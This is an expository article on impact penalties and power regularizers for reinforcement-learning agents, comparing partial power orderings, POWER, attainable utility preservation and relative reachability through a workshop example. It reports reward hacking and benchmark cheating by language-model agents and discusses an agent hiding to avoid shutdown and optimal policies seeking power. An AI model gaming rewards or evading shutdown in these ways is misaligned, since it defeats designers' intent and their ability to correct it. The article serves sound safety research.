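# Using partial power orderings in impact penalties and power regularizers for agents

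## Impact penalties, power and the need for a single number

An impact penalty is an amount that designers subtract from an artificial agent's reward when the agent changes its surroundings or what anyone could achieve in them. A power regularizer is a similar term in the agent's objective that discourages the agent from gaining power or taking it from people. Both belong to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Both need a numerical measure of power, because the designer has to subtract it from another number.

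The most cautious way to compare power ranks one situation above another only when it is at least as good for every goal in some set and better for at least one of them. Many pairs cannot be ranked this way because each situation is better for some goal. Mathematicians call a consistent ranking that may leave such pairs unranked a partial ordering. The designer does not need to know which goal matters most, but an agent that maximizes reward still has to act when its options are unranked.

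### States, rewards and doing nothing

Reinforcement learning usually models the agent's world as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state from the current state and the chosen action. A reward function assigns a number to each state (or to each pair of state and action), and a policy is a rule for picking actions. The designer sets a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, and a reward $t$ steps away is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, so later rewards count for less. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019), which introduced one of the best-known impact penalties, used $\gamma = 0.996$ by default. At that setting, a reward of 1 at every step forever is worth $1/(1-0.996) = 250$.

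The optimal value of a state $s$ for a reward function $R$ is the largest expected discounted total that any policy $\pi$ could collect from there:

$$V^*_R(s) = \max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t R(s_t) \,\middle|\, s_0 = s\right]$$

This formula does not tie $R$ to the agent's task. A broken saw lowers a workshop's optimal value for making chairs, but perhaps not for keeping the floor clean, whatever job the robot there has. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner and colleagues call optimal value in this role *attainable utility*, meaning the best expected total reward an agent could get for a given goal from a given situation. They compute it for a set of auxiliary goals, which are extra reward functions used only to measure how an action changes what the agent can achieve.

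Measuring a change requires a baseline. The same paper assumes that the agent always has a do-nothing action, or no-op, and compares every other action with it. According to *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), methods for avoiding side effects typically choose a baseline, often the course of events in which the agent takes no action, and penalize departures from it. But doing nothing isn't always harmless. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a robot that suddenly stops what it is doing while carrying a heavy box.

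### Why penalize impact or power at all

One motive for impact penalties is that people write bad reward functions. Amodei and colleagues imagined a robot whose reward depends only on getting a box across a room. If a vase stands in the way, the robot will probably knock it over, because a reward that covers only one aspect of the world implies indifference to the rest. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the robot could also damage the walls or the electrical sockets, and nobody can list everything. They therefore suggest penalizing change in general.

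They also suggested a penalty on influence, so that a cleaning robot would leave its bucket of water outside a room of delicate electronics even if it had no plan to use the water inside. But influence is hard to measure. An existing measure called empowerment counts, in bits, how much control an agent's actions give it over future states. A button that cuts the electricity to a million houses counts for at most one bit, because it has only two settings, pressed and not pressed.

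*Conservative Agency* points out that designers can correct a reward function after they see the agent misbehave, but the correction comes too late if the agent has already wrecked an expensive machine. Nobody knows in advance what the corrected reward function will be, so Turner and colleagues try to keep the agent able to pursue a broad set of goals, hoping that this also keeps it able to pursue the right one. This relies on the abilities to pursue different goals rising and falling together, which they often do. For example, a broken machine makes it harder to produce anything that people could have made with it.

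The premise about bad rewards has held up well. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, tested language models in a set of small grid worlds from 2017, each with an observed reward and, in the relevant cases, a hidden score for what the designer intended. In one of them, Boat Race, the agent earns reward for crossing arrow tiles and is supposed to complete laps. After reinforcement learning on the observed reward, models with 7 and 14 billion parameters shuttled back and forth over a single tile. Their observed reward settled at about +22 and their hidden score near 0, while completing laps would have earned about +50. Before training, the models scored near the floor and showed no such gap, so the training produced the gap.

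Boat Race contains nothing to break, so it is more relevant to bad rewards than to impact. The side-effects level in the same suite is a version of the box-pushing game Sokoban, in which the agent can push a box into a position from which it cannot retrieve it. Çağatan and Zhao tested four larger models on this level without any training on the task, and all four scored between 6.4 and 9.5 points lower on the hidden measure than on the observed one.

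More recent systems have the same trouble on realistic work. In *CheatBench*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave nine current agents hard assignments along with opportunities to cheat, such as a file containing the answer. Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest overall cheating rate, 11.2%, and Grok 4.7 the highest, 77.9%. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves, within its model, that a sufficiently capable agent maximizing a stand-in for the true reward will cause a catastrophe unless the designer specifies the stand-in with an astronomical number of bits. It also shows that if the agent's capabilities are limited tightly enough, even a modestly detailed stand-in lets it do better than it could with no information about the goal. A penalty on power is one way to attempt such a limit, though neither the theorem nor the experiments test whether it would work.

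The other motive is to limit the power an agent gains. Many goals are easier to reach with more options, so an agent may acquire options whatever its goal is. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved a version of this for Markov decision processes with certain symmetries. Suppose an agent can either shut down, which leaves it in one state forever, or stay on and choose among several states. If the same rewards are shuffled among all these states, the highest reward lands on one of the several states more often than on shutdown, so staying on is optimal for most reward functions in this sense. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that the usefulness of power for many goals does not show that agents will pursue it, let alone to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. A designer can accept this objection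 and still want the penalty, because a precaution can make sense even if the behavior it guards against is unlikely.

### One number, and a ranking with gaps

A reinforcement learner with an impact penalty scores each action by its task reward minus a weight times its measured impact, then takes the action with the highest score. Every action therefore needs an impact figure. If the designer leaves one out, the calculation treats it as zero, as if the action had been measured and found to have no impact.

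Partial orderings of power leave some pairs of options unranked, probably often. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defines one such ordering. Situation A confers at least as much power as situation B if the agent could bring about, from A, every probability distribution over outcomes that it could bring about from B. An agent that prefers some outcomes to others then has reason to prefer A, or at worst to be indifferent. But as Tarsney concedes, most real choices involve trade-offs, with each option closing off something that another leaves open, so this relation will rarely rank the options an agent faces. Looser definitions rank more pairs, but Tarsney proves that no notion of power that is useful across goals, in the paper's sense, ranks every pair.

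Tarsney wants to predict what agents will do, and gaps in the ordering matter less for that purpose when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. The same should hold for penalties. An action that puts nearly everything within the agent's reach is better for almost any goal, and a partial ordering can flag it. Ordinary cases are harder. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) compares a wealthy but housebound person with a poor but mobile one. Each has an advantage the other lacks, so deciding which is more powerful requires some further input, such as what they want to do.

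### Four actions in a workshop

A small example with made-up figures illustrates the difficulty. A workshop robot earns a task reward for doing its job, and its designer has picked three auxiliary goals: making wooden parts (goal 1), making metal parts (goal 2) and keeping the workshop tidy (goal 3). The robot can do one of four things.

- **Wait.** It does nothing. This is the baseline.
- **Expand.** It takes over the electricity supply of the building next door, which helps with everything.
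- **Damage.** It rushes the job and ruins the saw, which hurts only the making of wooden parts.
- **Convert.** It strips the motor out of the metal press and fits it to the saw.

The table lists the task reward for each action and the robot's attainable utility for each auxiliary goal afterwards.

| Action | Task reward | Goal 1 | Goal 2 | Goal 3 | Compared with wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wait | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 | (baseline) |
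| expand | 1.0 | 8 | 8 | 8 | dominates it |
| damage | 0.7 | 2 | 5 | 5 | wait dominates damage |
| convert | 0.9 | 9 | 2 | 5 | incomparable |

One situation *dominates* another when it is at least as good for every goal in the set and better for at least one. Expand dominates wait because it scores 8 to wait's 5 on all three goals. Wait dominates damage because it scores 5 to damage's 2 on goal 1 and the two tie on goals 2 and 3. Expand therefore also dominates damage.

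Convert has the *change vector* (+4, −3, 0), which lists the change from the baseline on each goal. Convert makes the robot better at wooden parts and worse at metal ones, so it is ahead of wait on goal 1 and behind it on goal 2. The two actions are therefore *incomparable*. Convert is also incomparable with expand (9 against 8 on goal 1, but 2 against 8 on goal 2) and with damage (9 against 2 on goal 1, but 2 against 5 on goal 2). The ordering ranks the other three of the six possible pairs of actions.

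Without any penalty the robot expands, because expanding has the highest task reward, 1.0. Suppose the designer wants to discourage gains in the robot's power. Expanding is such a gain under the ordering, but the ordering doesn't determine how large the penalty should be. A penalty of 0.5 leaves expanding with a total of 0.5, still better than the 0 for waiting. A penalty of 1.5 lowers the total to −0.5, which is worse than waiting. Both penalties are consistent with the ordering, so even where it ranks a pair, the designer has to get the size of the penalty from somewhere else.

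For convert, the partial ordering doesn't even show whether power rises or falls. The designer can get an answer by averaging over the goals, but the answer depends on the weights. With equal weights, convert comes to 16/3, or about 5.3, against 5 for waiting, and counts as a slight gain in power. If goal 2 gets half the weight and the other two a quarter each, convert comes to 4.5 and counts as a loss. POWER, the formal measure in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, is an average of this general kind, taking normalized optimal value over a chosen distribution of goals. Turner and colleagues acknowledge how much depends on that choice. If the distribution puts all its weight on the goal of being shut down, the shutdown state has maximal POWER.

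### Whose power

The figures in the table describe the robot's own abilities, and the designer would mostly like them neither to rise nor to fall. Losses are bad because a ruined saw stays ruined when someone corrects the reward function. *Conservative Agency* uses the example of shutdown to show why gains can be bad too. Suppose the agent predicts that its designers will switch it off if it does nothing. If it hides somewhere in the factory, it stays on, and its attainable utilities end up higher than under the baseline. A penalty on losses alone would not apply here, so Turner and colleagues penalize gains as well.

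The same figures could instead describe the abilities of a person who works in the shop. Expand is then good, because the person can do more of everything, and damage is plainly a harm. The dominance relations are unchanged, and convert is still incomparable with waiting, but the designer now wants the opposite response to expand.

Reachability penalties penalize an agent for making states of the world harder to reach. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) object that these penalties and attainable utility penalties track what an agent's actions rule out from the agent's own perspective, and do not measure human capability. They propose instead an objective that rewards the agent for increasing human power. They calculate this power from each person's chance of attaining a wide range of possible goals, and give extra weight to the people who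 have the least of it.

Flipping the sign may not be enough, because the two kinds of power may need to be measured differently. Oberman studies an AI that only gives advice, and measures the human's power by what the person can still guarantee whatever the advisor says. The advisor's power is how far its messages could push events away from the course the person would otherwise have taken, which includes its ability to do damage. Oberman argues that a single measure for both would either count the person's own resourcefulness as the advisor's power or miss messages that close off options without changing what happens.

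## How an ordering that holds for every goal ranks changes in power

Oberman uses the same two-layer definition for the person's power and the advisor's power. The first layer is a partial ordering by inclusion, like Tarsney's, but it compares sets of whole futures that an agent could bring about, rather than distributions over final outcomes. The second layer assigns each set of futures a number, using any rule under which a set never gets a smaller number than a set it contains.

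A future has an exact meaning here. Pick a policy $\pi$ and a starting state $x$, and record the share of discounted time that the agent spends in each state $s$ taking each action $a$:

$$f^{\pi}_x(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t \Pr(s_t=s,\, a_t=a \mid s_0=x,\, \pi)$$

The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the shares add up to 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a robot that starts in the workshop, moves to the yard at the first step and stays there spends 10% of its discounted time in the workshop and 90% in the yard. The feasible set $\mathcal{F}(x)$ contains these records for every policy available from $x$. State $x$ has at least as much power as another state $x'$ when $\mathcal{F}(x)$ contains $\mathcal{F}(x')$.

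A scalarization is any rule that turns a list of values into one number. Oberman uses the word for the rules of the second layer, such as empowerment or averaging optimal value over a distribution of goals. When the first layer ranks two states, no scalarization of this kind reverses the ranking, though some may produce ties (a rule that gives every set the number 0 also qualifies). Scalarizations can therefore contradict each other only on incomparable pairs, so a theorem proved with the ordering alone holds for all of them. Because the ordering gives the direction of a change but not its size, Oberman uses it to prove that power declines and uses a scalarization to measure how much the person has lost.

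### Why inclusion and "better for every goal" are the same test

Oberman states that $\mathcal{F}(x)$ contains $\mathcal{F}(x')$ exactly when $x$ has at least as high an optimal value as $x'$ for every utility function $u$ on states and actions. The equivalence rests on the fact that a policy's value is a weighted sum of its time shares:

$$V^{\pi}_u(x) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a} f^{\pi}_x(s,a)\,u(s,a)$$

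One direction is easy. If every future available from $x'$ is also available from $x$, then for any $u$, the best future available from $x$ is at least as good as the best available from $x'$.

For the other direction, suppose that $\mathcal{F}(x)$ does not include all of $\mathcal{F}(x')$, so some future $f'$ is available from $x'$ but not from $x$. The set $\mathcal{F}(x)$ is closed, and it has no dents or holes, because an agent that can produce two futures can also produce any mixture of them by randomizing between the policies. A flat surface therefore separates the set from any point outside it. In two dimensions, this surface is a straight line with the whole set on one side and the point on the other. The direction perpendicular to the surface assigns a number to every pair of state and action, so it is a utility function. Under that utility function, $f'$ scores higher than anything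 in $\mathcal{F}(x)$, so $x'$ has a higher optimal value than $x$.

The argument is related to a theorem about information that David Blackwell proved in the early 1950s. One source of information is at least as valuable as another in every decision problem exactly when it allows every pattern of state-dependent actions that the other allows. *Complementary Information Sources* (Wang, 2026) gives a short proof, which again uses a separating surface for the hard direction. The paper also gives an example of two sources that Blackwell's ordering leaves unranked. There are three equally likely states, and one source reveals whether the first is the true one while the other reveals whether the third is. Someone who has to say whether the first state is true is right with probability 1 using the first source and 2/3 using the other. For the third state, these probabilities are swapped.

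### A finite list of goals

A designer with a finite list of auxiliary goals can check dominance directly from the change vector $\Delta = (\Delta_1, \dots, \Delta_n)$. An action is at least as good as the baseline for every goal on the list exactly when

$$\sum_i w_i \Delta_i \ge 0 \quad \text{for all weights } w_1, \dots, w_n \ge 0.$$

If no entry of $\Delta$ is negative, no sum of the entries with nonnegative weights can be negative. If some entry $\Delta_i$ is negative, putting all the weight on goal $i$ gives a negative sum. So when an action dominates the baseline, weighted power doesn't fall under any nonnegative weighting of the goals, and it rises under any weighting that gives every goal positive weight.

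When the workshop robot converts the metal press, the change vector is (+4, −3, 0). Power falls under a weighting when $3w_2 > 4w_1$, that is, when metal parts get more than 4/3 the weight of wooden parts. Forbidding zero weights doesn't prevent this, because a designer can give every goal some weight and still exceed that ratio.

However, checking only the listed goals can miss a combination of them, because weighting the entries of a change vector isn't the same as weighting the goals themselves. Suppose the extra electricity lets the robot run either machine at a high rate but not both, so it can make 8 units of wooden parts or 8 of metal parts. If it waits, it can make 5 of each. Expanding is better for both listed goals, 8 to 5. But for a goal that values wooden and metal parts equally, at half a point per unit, expanding is worth 4 and waiting is worth 5. This goal isn't on the list,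 but Oberman's first layer includes every combination and would leave the two actions unranked. A short list therefore ranks more pairs than the full ordering does, and some of the extra rankings hold only because the designer left goals off the list.

### If every goal counts, no two states rank

The natural response is to admit every goal. But with $\gamma$ below 1, doing so destroys the ordering. Take any two distinct states $x$ and $x'$, and let $R$ give a reward of 1 in $x'$ and 0 everywhere else. An agent that starts in $x'$ collects a reward at once, so $V^*_R(x') \ge 1$. An agent that starts in $x$ gets nothing at first and can reach $x'$ after one step at the earliest, when discounting has already reduced everything that follows by a factor of at least $\gamma$. Hence

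$$V^*_R(x) \le \gamma\, V^*_R(x') < V^*_R(x').$$

Rewarding only $x$ gives the opposite result. Each state is better for some goal, so the two are incomparable. The same argument works for every pair of states in every Markov decision process, because an agent that starts in $x'$ spends at least $1-\gamma$ of its discounted time there, and the largest share of time in $x'$ that it can achieve by starting elsewhere is always smaller than the largest share it can achieve by starting in $x'$.

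Oberman notes that many pairs are incomparable under the first layer. If utilities can reward any state, every pair of different states of one process is incomparable. Even the robot's takeover of the neighbor's electricity no longer counts as a gain, because one admissible goal rewards the exact state in which the robot left the electricity alone.

The margin can be tiny. At $\gamma = 0.996$, if the agent can stay in $x'$ forever, starting there is worth 250 and starting one step away is worth 249. Yet the ordering treats a one-step delay and the loss of a whole industry alike, because either is enough to make a pair incomparable. To rank anything, an ordering has to ignore such head starts, and there are at least three ways to do that.

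### Restricting the goals

The designer can restrict the goals to those that ignore where the agent is. Tarsney does this with finite decision trees, in which an agent passes through choices and chance events until it reaches a final outcome. Utility depends only on the outcome, so no goal rewards being at a particular point in the tree. With that restriction, inclusion ranks some familiar pairs of situations. With a little idealization, an agent that survives could do nothing and get the same probabilities of outcomes as if it had been destroyed, so survival gives it at least as much power as destruction. Free information never reduces power either, since an agent can always ignore what it learns.

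Oberman's main use of the ordering also depends on a restriction of this kind. The theorem compares a person in the same task state $x$ at two levels of influence, where influence $\varepsilon$ is the share of the person's behavior that follows the advice. As $\varepsilon$ rises, the value the person can guarantee stays the same or falls for every utility function. The proof assumes that the advisor can recommend anything the person might have done anyway. An advisor with more influence can then imitate one with less by using the extra influence to recommend the person's own choices, so the worst it can do is at least as bad. In the simplest example, the person chooses each round between a hard task worth 1 and an easy one worth 0, and the guaranteed value per round is $1-\varepsilon$.

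This result covers every utility function on task states and actions, but not those that also reward $\varepsilon$ itself. The agreement would no longer be unanimous if it included a person who valued relying on the advisor for its own sake. Excluding that preference seems reasonable when the subject is control over the task, but it is still an assumption about which goals matter.

Wang explains that economists who compare sources of information similarly sometimes consider only problems in which a higher action becomes more attractive as the state gets higher, such as choosing a more intense treatment as an illness gets worse. For suitably regular sources, one source ranks above another in an ordering named after Erich Lehmann exactly when it is more valuable in all of these problems. Requiring agreement across fewer problems keeps every existing ranking and may add more. To rely on the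 added rankings, the designer has to know that the excluded problems will not come up.

### POWER and the reward for the current state

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and colleagues remove the head start from the measure itself. They begin with average optimal value and object that it credits the agent for being in its current state, over which it has no control. It also tends to grow without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1. POWER corrects both faults:

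$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is a distribution over reward functions. Subtracting $R(s)$ leaves only the reward the agent can collect from the next step on. Those later steps have a total discount weight of $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, so the factor in front turns the sum into an average reward per step.

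The same subtraction can at least partly fix the goal-by-goal ordering, which then compares $V^*_R(s) - R(s)$ across states for every reward function $R$. Suppose the robot can switch itself off in one step and then stays off forever. While it is on, its remaining value is at least $\gamma$ times the value of being off, because it could switch off now. Once it is off, its remaining value is exactly that amount. Being on therefore ranks at least as high as being off for every reward function, so it also has at least as much POWER under any distribution over reward functions.

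But the ranking fails if the switch is two steps away, because dropping the current reward removes a head start of only one step. When only the off state carries a reward and $\gamma = 0.996$, a robot that is already off has a remaining value of 249, while a robot two steps from the switch has about 248. A reward for some other state that the running robot can reach gives the opposite order, so the pair is incomparable again.

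POWER gives every state a number, so any two states can be compared, but the numbers depend on $\mathcal{D}$. Turner and colleagues compute them for a small example in which each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. A terminal state, which the agent can never leave, has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one draw. A state from which the agent can settle in either of two places has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws. In a third state, the agent can stay put or alternate with a neighbor where it cannot remain, and the state's POWER approaches 7/12 as $\gamma$ approaches 1. These values match the intuition that more options mean more power.

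If $\mathcal{D}$ instead puts all its weight on being shut down, the order flips. The terminal state's POWER rises to 1, while the state with two places to settle drops to 0, because the agent cannot reach the terminal state from there. A penalty on gains in POWER would then apply when the agent shuts down. A designer would be unlikely to choose this distribution on purpose, but the formula allows it.

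Oberman also objects that POWER mixes control with luck. A state where the agent gets high rewards whatever it does has high POWER, even though the agent controls nothing. Subtracting $R(s)$ does not fix this, because the agent can keep receiving such rewards at later steps.

For small differences, however, POWER works better than the ordering. Turner and colleagues prove that if two states can each reach the other in one step with certainty, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, their POWER differs by at most $1-\gamma$ for every distribution over such rewards. At $\gamma = 0.996$, this bound is 0.004. A POWER penalty is therefore close to zero for a step that the agent can immediately reverse, while the ordering over all discounted goals shows only that the two states are incomparable.

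### Average reward

Delay stops mattering altogether if the agent cares only about its average reward in the long run. Write $g^*_R(x)$ for the best long-run average that it can get from $x$. Suppose the agent has a policy that takes it from $x$ to $x'$ with probability 1. It can go to $x'$ and then do whatever is best from there, and the steps spent on the way have no effect on the average. So for every reward function,

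$$g^*_R(x) \ge g^*_R(x').$$

A state therefore ranks at least as high as any state the agent can reach from it with certainty. Two states tie if the agent can reach each from the other with certainty. If the robot can ruin the saw but cannot repair it, the state with a working saw ranks at least as high as the state with a ruined one for every goal, and strictly higher for any goal that needs the saw. The ordering now works without restricting the goals. It still leaves states on different branches of an irreversible fork unranked, because for each branch, some goal rewards only a state at the end of that branch.

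The price is that the agent's own acts never count as gains over the state it was in. If an action surely leads from $x$ to $x'$, then $x'$ ranks no higher than $x$, because whatever the agent can do with its new power it could already have done by first acquiring it. (When the result depends on chance, a lucky outcome can rank higher, but the expected value of $g^*_R$ over the outcomes cannot.)

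An act can count as a gain in power only when compared with inaction, and only if the agent would have lost options by doing nothing. The clearest case is the agent that hides in the factory to avoid being switched off. It has no more options than before it hid, but more than if it had done nothing.

In the workshop, expanding scores 8 on every goal and waiting scores 5. Under average reward, these scores are possible only if the robot loses the chance to take the electricity when it waits. If it could still take the electricity tomorrow, waiting would also be worth at least 8 on every goal. The robot must also lose the chance to strip the metal press. Otherwise, waiting would be worth at least 9 for wooden parts and would keep its 5 for metal parts, so it would dominate stripping the press. The table therefore describes a case where the robot loses both chances by waiting, as might happen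 if the neighbors return in the evening and somebody locks up the tools.

This happens with discounting as well as with infinite averages. If rewards are nonnegative, an action that is certain to lead from $x$ to $x'$ in one step can raise attainable utility by a factor of at most $1/\gamma$, an increase of at most about 0.4% at $\gamma = 0.996$. Measuring power by what a patient, perfectly competent agent could eventually do therefore makes destruction much easier to detect than acquisition. Such a measure is much more useful to a designer worried about damage, such as ruined saws, than to one worried about takeovers.

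If a measure of power ignores delay, it can also rank one state above another even though most goals favor heading for the lower-ranked state. Turner and colleagues construct an environment in which one state has a POWER of 3/4 and another has 2/3 when $\gamma$ is 1, with uniform rewards as before. The stronger state offers every useful long-run behavior that the weaker one does, so it is at least as good for every goal under average reward. Yet when the agent has to choose between them with $\gamma$ just below 1, heading for the stronger state is optimal with probability only 1/3. For most reward functions, going through the stronger state delays the agent in getting to something it could reach sooner by the other route.

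### Counting goals instead of requiring unanimity

Another option is to give up unanimity and ask which state is better for most goals. "Most" is hard to define over infinitely many reward functions, so Turner and colleagues reuse the shuffling behind their result about shutdown. They start from one reward function, or one distribution over them, and consider every shuffled version. In the resulting ordering, which they compare to a vote, state $s$ ranks at least as high as $s'$ if, for every starting point, at least as many shuffled versions give $s$ strictly more POWER than $s'$ as give it strictly less.

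Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, extend the approach to agents that do not choose optimally. They count the goals that favor each option in a simplified game of Pac-Man, where the player can die at once or survive to eat either a cherry or an apple. Of the six ways to assign the utilities 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes, four favor survival because they give the 10 to a fruit, and two give it to death. More generally, if one set of options contains $n$ copies of another in the paper's sense, the shuffled goals that favor the larger set outnumber those that favor the smaller one by at least $n$ to 1.

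This relation ranks pairs that unanimity cannot, including the terminal state and the state with two places to settle. But it weighs every shuffled version equally, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some may be much more likely than others to be the goal someone specifies. It also counts how many goals benefit but ignores how much each one gains.

Another difficulty is that the results hold for only one pair at a time. $a$ may have less POWER than $b$ for most versions, and $b$ less than $c$ for most versions, without the two majorities being the same. Turner and Tadepalli prove only a limited form of transitivity, the property that lets rankings chain together. If $b$ ranks above $c$ for most versions, $a$ ranks at least as high as $b$ for all of them, and $c$ ranks at least as high as $d$ for all of them, then $a$ ranks above $d$ for most. Under this result, a chain can include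 only one comparison that holds for most versions, and the others must hold for all of them.

Majority comparisons cannot always be chained. Suppose six shuffled versions of a goal split evenly into three groups, which rank three options as $a > b > c$, as $b > c > a$ and as $c > a > b$. Then $a$ beats $b$, $b$ beats $c$, and $c$ beats $a$, each by four to two. These rankings are arbitrary, and the POWER of states in a real decision process may never form such a cycle. If it did, an agent could go round the cycle and register a gain in power at every step, yet end up where it started.

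### No complete ranking without the goals

Tarsney also goes beyond plain inclusion by treating outcomes as interchangeable. One position counts as more powerful than another if, after some relabeling of the outcomes, its set of available lotteries (probability distributions over outcomes) would contain the other's. This ranks more pairs, but an extra option may not make an agent more likely to choose the position ranked as more powerful. Suppose going up gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, while going down offers a choice between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Going down is more powerful by this test, since swapping outcomes 1 and 2 turns the lottery from going up into the first lottery available from going down. Yet an agent goes up if it prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 and down if it prefers 2 to 1, and nothing makes either preference more likely.

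Tarsney's theorem that no useful notion of power ranks every pair depends on what "useful" means. The ranking has to predict the choices of an agent whose goals are unknown, in the sense that a higher-ranked option is never the less likely choice. Ignorance here means that every outcome is equally likely to have any given utility. Tarsney's counterexample uses two options and $n$ possible outcomes, with $n$ at least 3:

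- **Avoid.** The agent rules out one outcome of its choice, and each of the others then has probability $1/(n-1)$.
- **Aim.** The agent picks one outcome and raises its probability to $3/(n+2)$, while each of the others has probability $1/(n+2)$.

An agent that is easy to please gives one outcome a utility of 0 and all the rest a utility of 1. Its expected utility is 1 if it avoids the bad outcome and $(n+1)/(n+2)$ if it aims. An agent that is hard to please gives one outcome a utility of 1 and the rest 0, so it gets $1/(n-1)$ by avoiding and $3/(n+2)$ by aiming. With ten outcomes, the easily pleased agent avoids, because avoiding gets it 1 and aiming about 0.92. The other agent aims, because aiming gets it 0.25 and avoiding about 0.11.

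Both kinds of agent are consistent with complete ignorance about which outcomes are good, but the difference in how many outcomes are good is enough to reverse the choice. Tarsney's definition of ignorance also requires that no utility function be ruled out, but distributions that meet this requirement can be arbitrarily close to either kind of agent. A complete ranking must place one option at least as high as the other, and for either option, some admissible distribution of goals makes it the less likely choice.

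Tarsney concludes that an agent's options cannot always be ranked by power without substantive information about its final goals. Complete measures such as POWER exist, but the theorem implies that none can match what agents are likely to choose under every distribution that treats outcomes alike. A designer who wants a number for every action therefore has to assume more about the goals than that all outcomes are treated alike.

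## How attainable utility and reachability penalties produce a number

*Conservative Agency*, by Turner and colleagues, introduced attainable utility preservation (AUP), a penalty that scores each action by adding up the sizes of the changes it causes in the agent's attainable utilities, whether up or down. Relative reachability, a slightly older penalty, adds up only losses. Neither calculation depends on whether power rose or fell overall, so both still produce a number when an action brings gains for some goals and losses for others. But the designer has to supply a list of goals, their units, a baseline and a weight.

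### Attainable utility preservation step by step

The designer first picks a finite list of auxiliary reward functions $R_1, \dots, R_n$. Turner and colleagues generated theirs at random, drawing a reward between 0 and 1 for each state. The list does not have to include the reward function the designer would have written with perfect foresight.

The agent then learns a set of Q-values for each goal. $Q_{R_i}(s,a)$ is the best expected discounted total that the agent could still get for goal $i$ if it took action $a$ in state $s$ now and did whatever is best for that goal afterwards. It is the attainable utility for goal $i$ just after the agent commits to $a$. Whenever the agent takes $a$ in $s$ and ends up in $s'$, it moves its estimate of $Q_{R_i}(s,a)$ toward

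$$R_i(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_{R_i}(s',a'),$$

which is the goal's reward for this step plus the discounted value of the best next action. Each step updates the estimates for all the goals, so the agent can learn what it could achieve for a goal without ever pursuing it.

Next, the agent compares each action with the no-op, written $\varnothing$, and adds up the absolute differences:

$$\text{Penalty}(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left| Q_{R_i}(s,a) - Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing) \right|$$

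Doing nothing always has a penalty of 0. A rise of 3 in one attainable utility costs as much as a fall of 3.

This sum depends on the units of the auxiliary rewards, so AUP divides it by a scale. If the rewards are never negative, the scale can be the agent's total attainable utility after doing nothing, $\sum_i Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)$. The scale can also be the penalty of a mild reference action. Turner's early post on AUP, *Towards a New Impact Measure*, proposes building a device that makes a single paperclip and using its impact as the unit.

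Finally, the designer chooses a weight $\lambda$, and the agent maximizes the discounted total of

$$R(s,a) \;-\; \lambda \cdot \text{Penalty}(s,a) \,/\, \text{Scale}(s).$$

In the workshop, waiting leaves the robot with a value of 5 for each of the three goals, so the scale is 15. Converting the metal press changes these values by +4, −3 and 0, for a penalty of 7. With $\lambda = 1$, converting is worth $0.9 - 7/15$, or about 0.43. AUP therefore assigns a score to an action that the partial ordering could not rank against waiting.

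### Relative reachability

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, describe what an agent can achieve by the states it can get to. They define the reachability of state $y$ from state $x$ as

$$\rho(x;y) = \max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{N_\pi(x;y)}\right],$$

where $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps that policy $\pi$ takes to get from $x$ to $y$. Reachability is 1 if the agent is already in $y$, $\gamma^n$ if it can certainly get there in $n$ steps and no sooner, and 0 if it can never get there. Without discounting ($\gamma = 1$), it is the highest probability of ever arriving.

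If the agent is in state $s$ and the baseline state is $s'$, the penalty is the average loss of reachability over all the states in the set $\mathcal{S}$:

$$d(s;s') = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_{y\in\mathcal{S}} \max\big(\rho(s';y) - \rho(s;y),\; 0\big)$$

The maximum with 0 discards gains. An agent that opens up new states without making any others harder to reach pays nothing.

Earlier methods checked only whether the agent could return to a single state, usually its starting state. Krakovna and colleagues show why this is too crude with a level in which a box blocks the way to the goal. The agent can push the box down into a corner, where it stays permanently, or take a slightly longer route and push it to the right. The agent can later push the box back from the right, but it then ends up on the other side of the box, so it cannot restore the exact starting state. Both routes therefore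 receive the maximum penalty, and the agent takes the shorter one. Relative reachability penalizes the corner route more because a box in the corner makes many more states unreachable.

Counting states can still give odd results. Suppose a room contains $n$ vases that the agent can break but not repair, and ignore discounting and everything else in the room. From the intact room, the agent can reach all $2^n$ combinations of broken and unbroken vases. After it breaks $k$ of them, it can reach only $2^{n-k}$, so the penalty is $1 - 2^{-k}$. This is 0.5 for one vase, 0.75 for two and just under 1 for a hundred, so breaking a hundred vases is penalized less than twice as much as breaking one. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving the states different weights, perhaps learned from human feedback, because people care about reaching some states much more than others.

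They also point out that AUP and relative reachability have the same form:

$$\sum_x w_x\, f\big(V_x(s') - V_x(s)\big)$$

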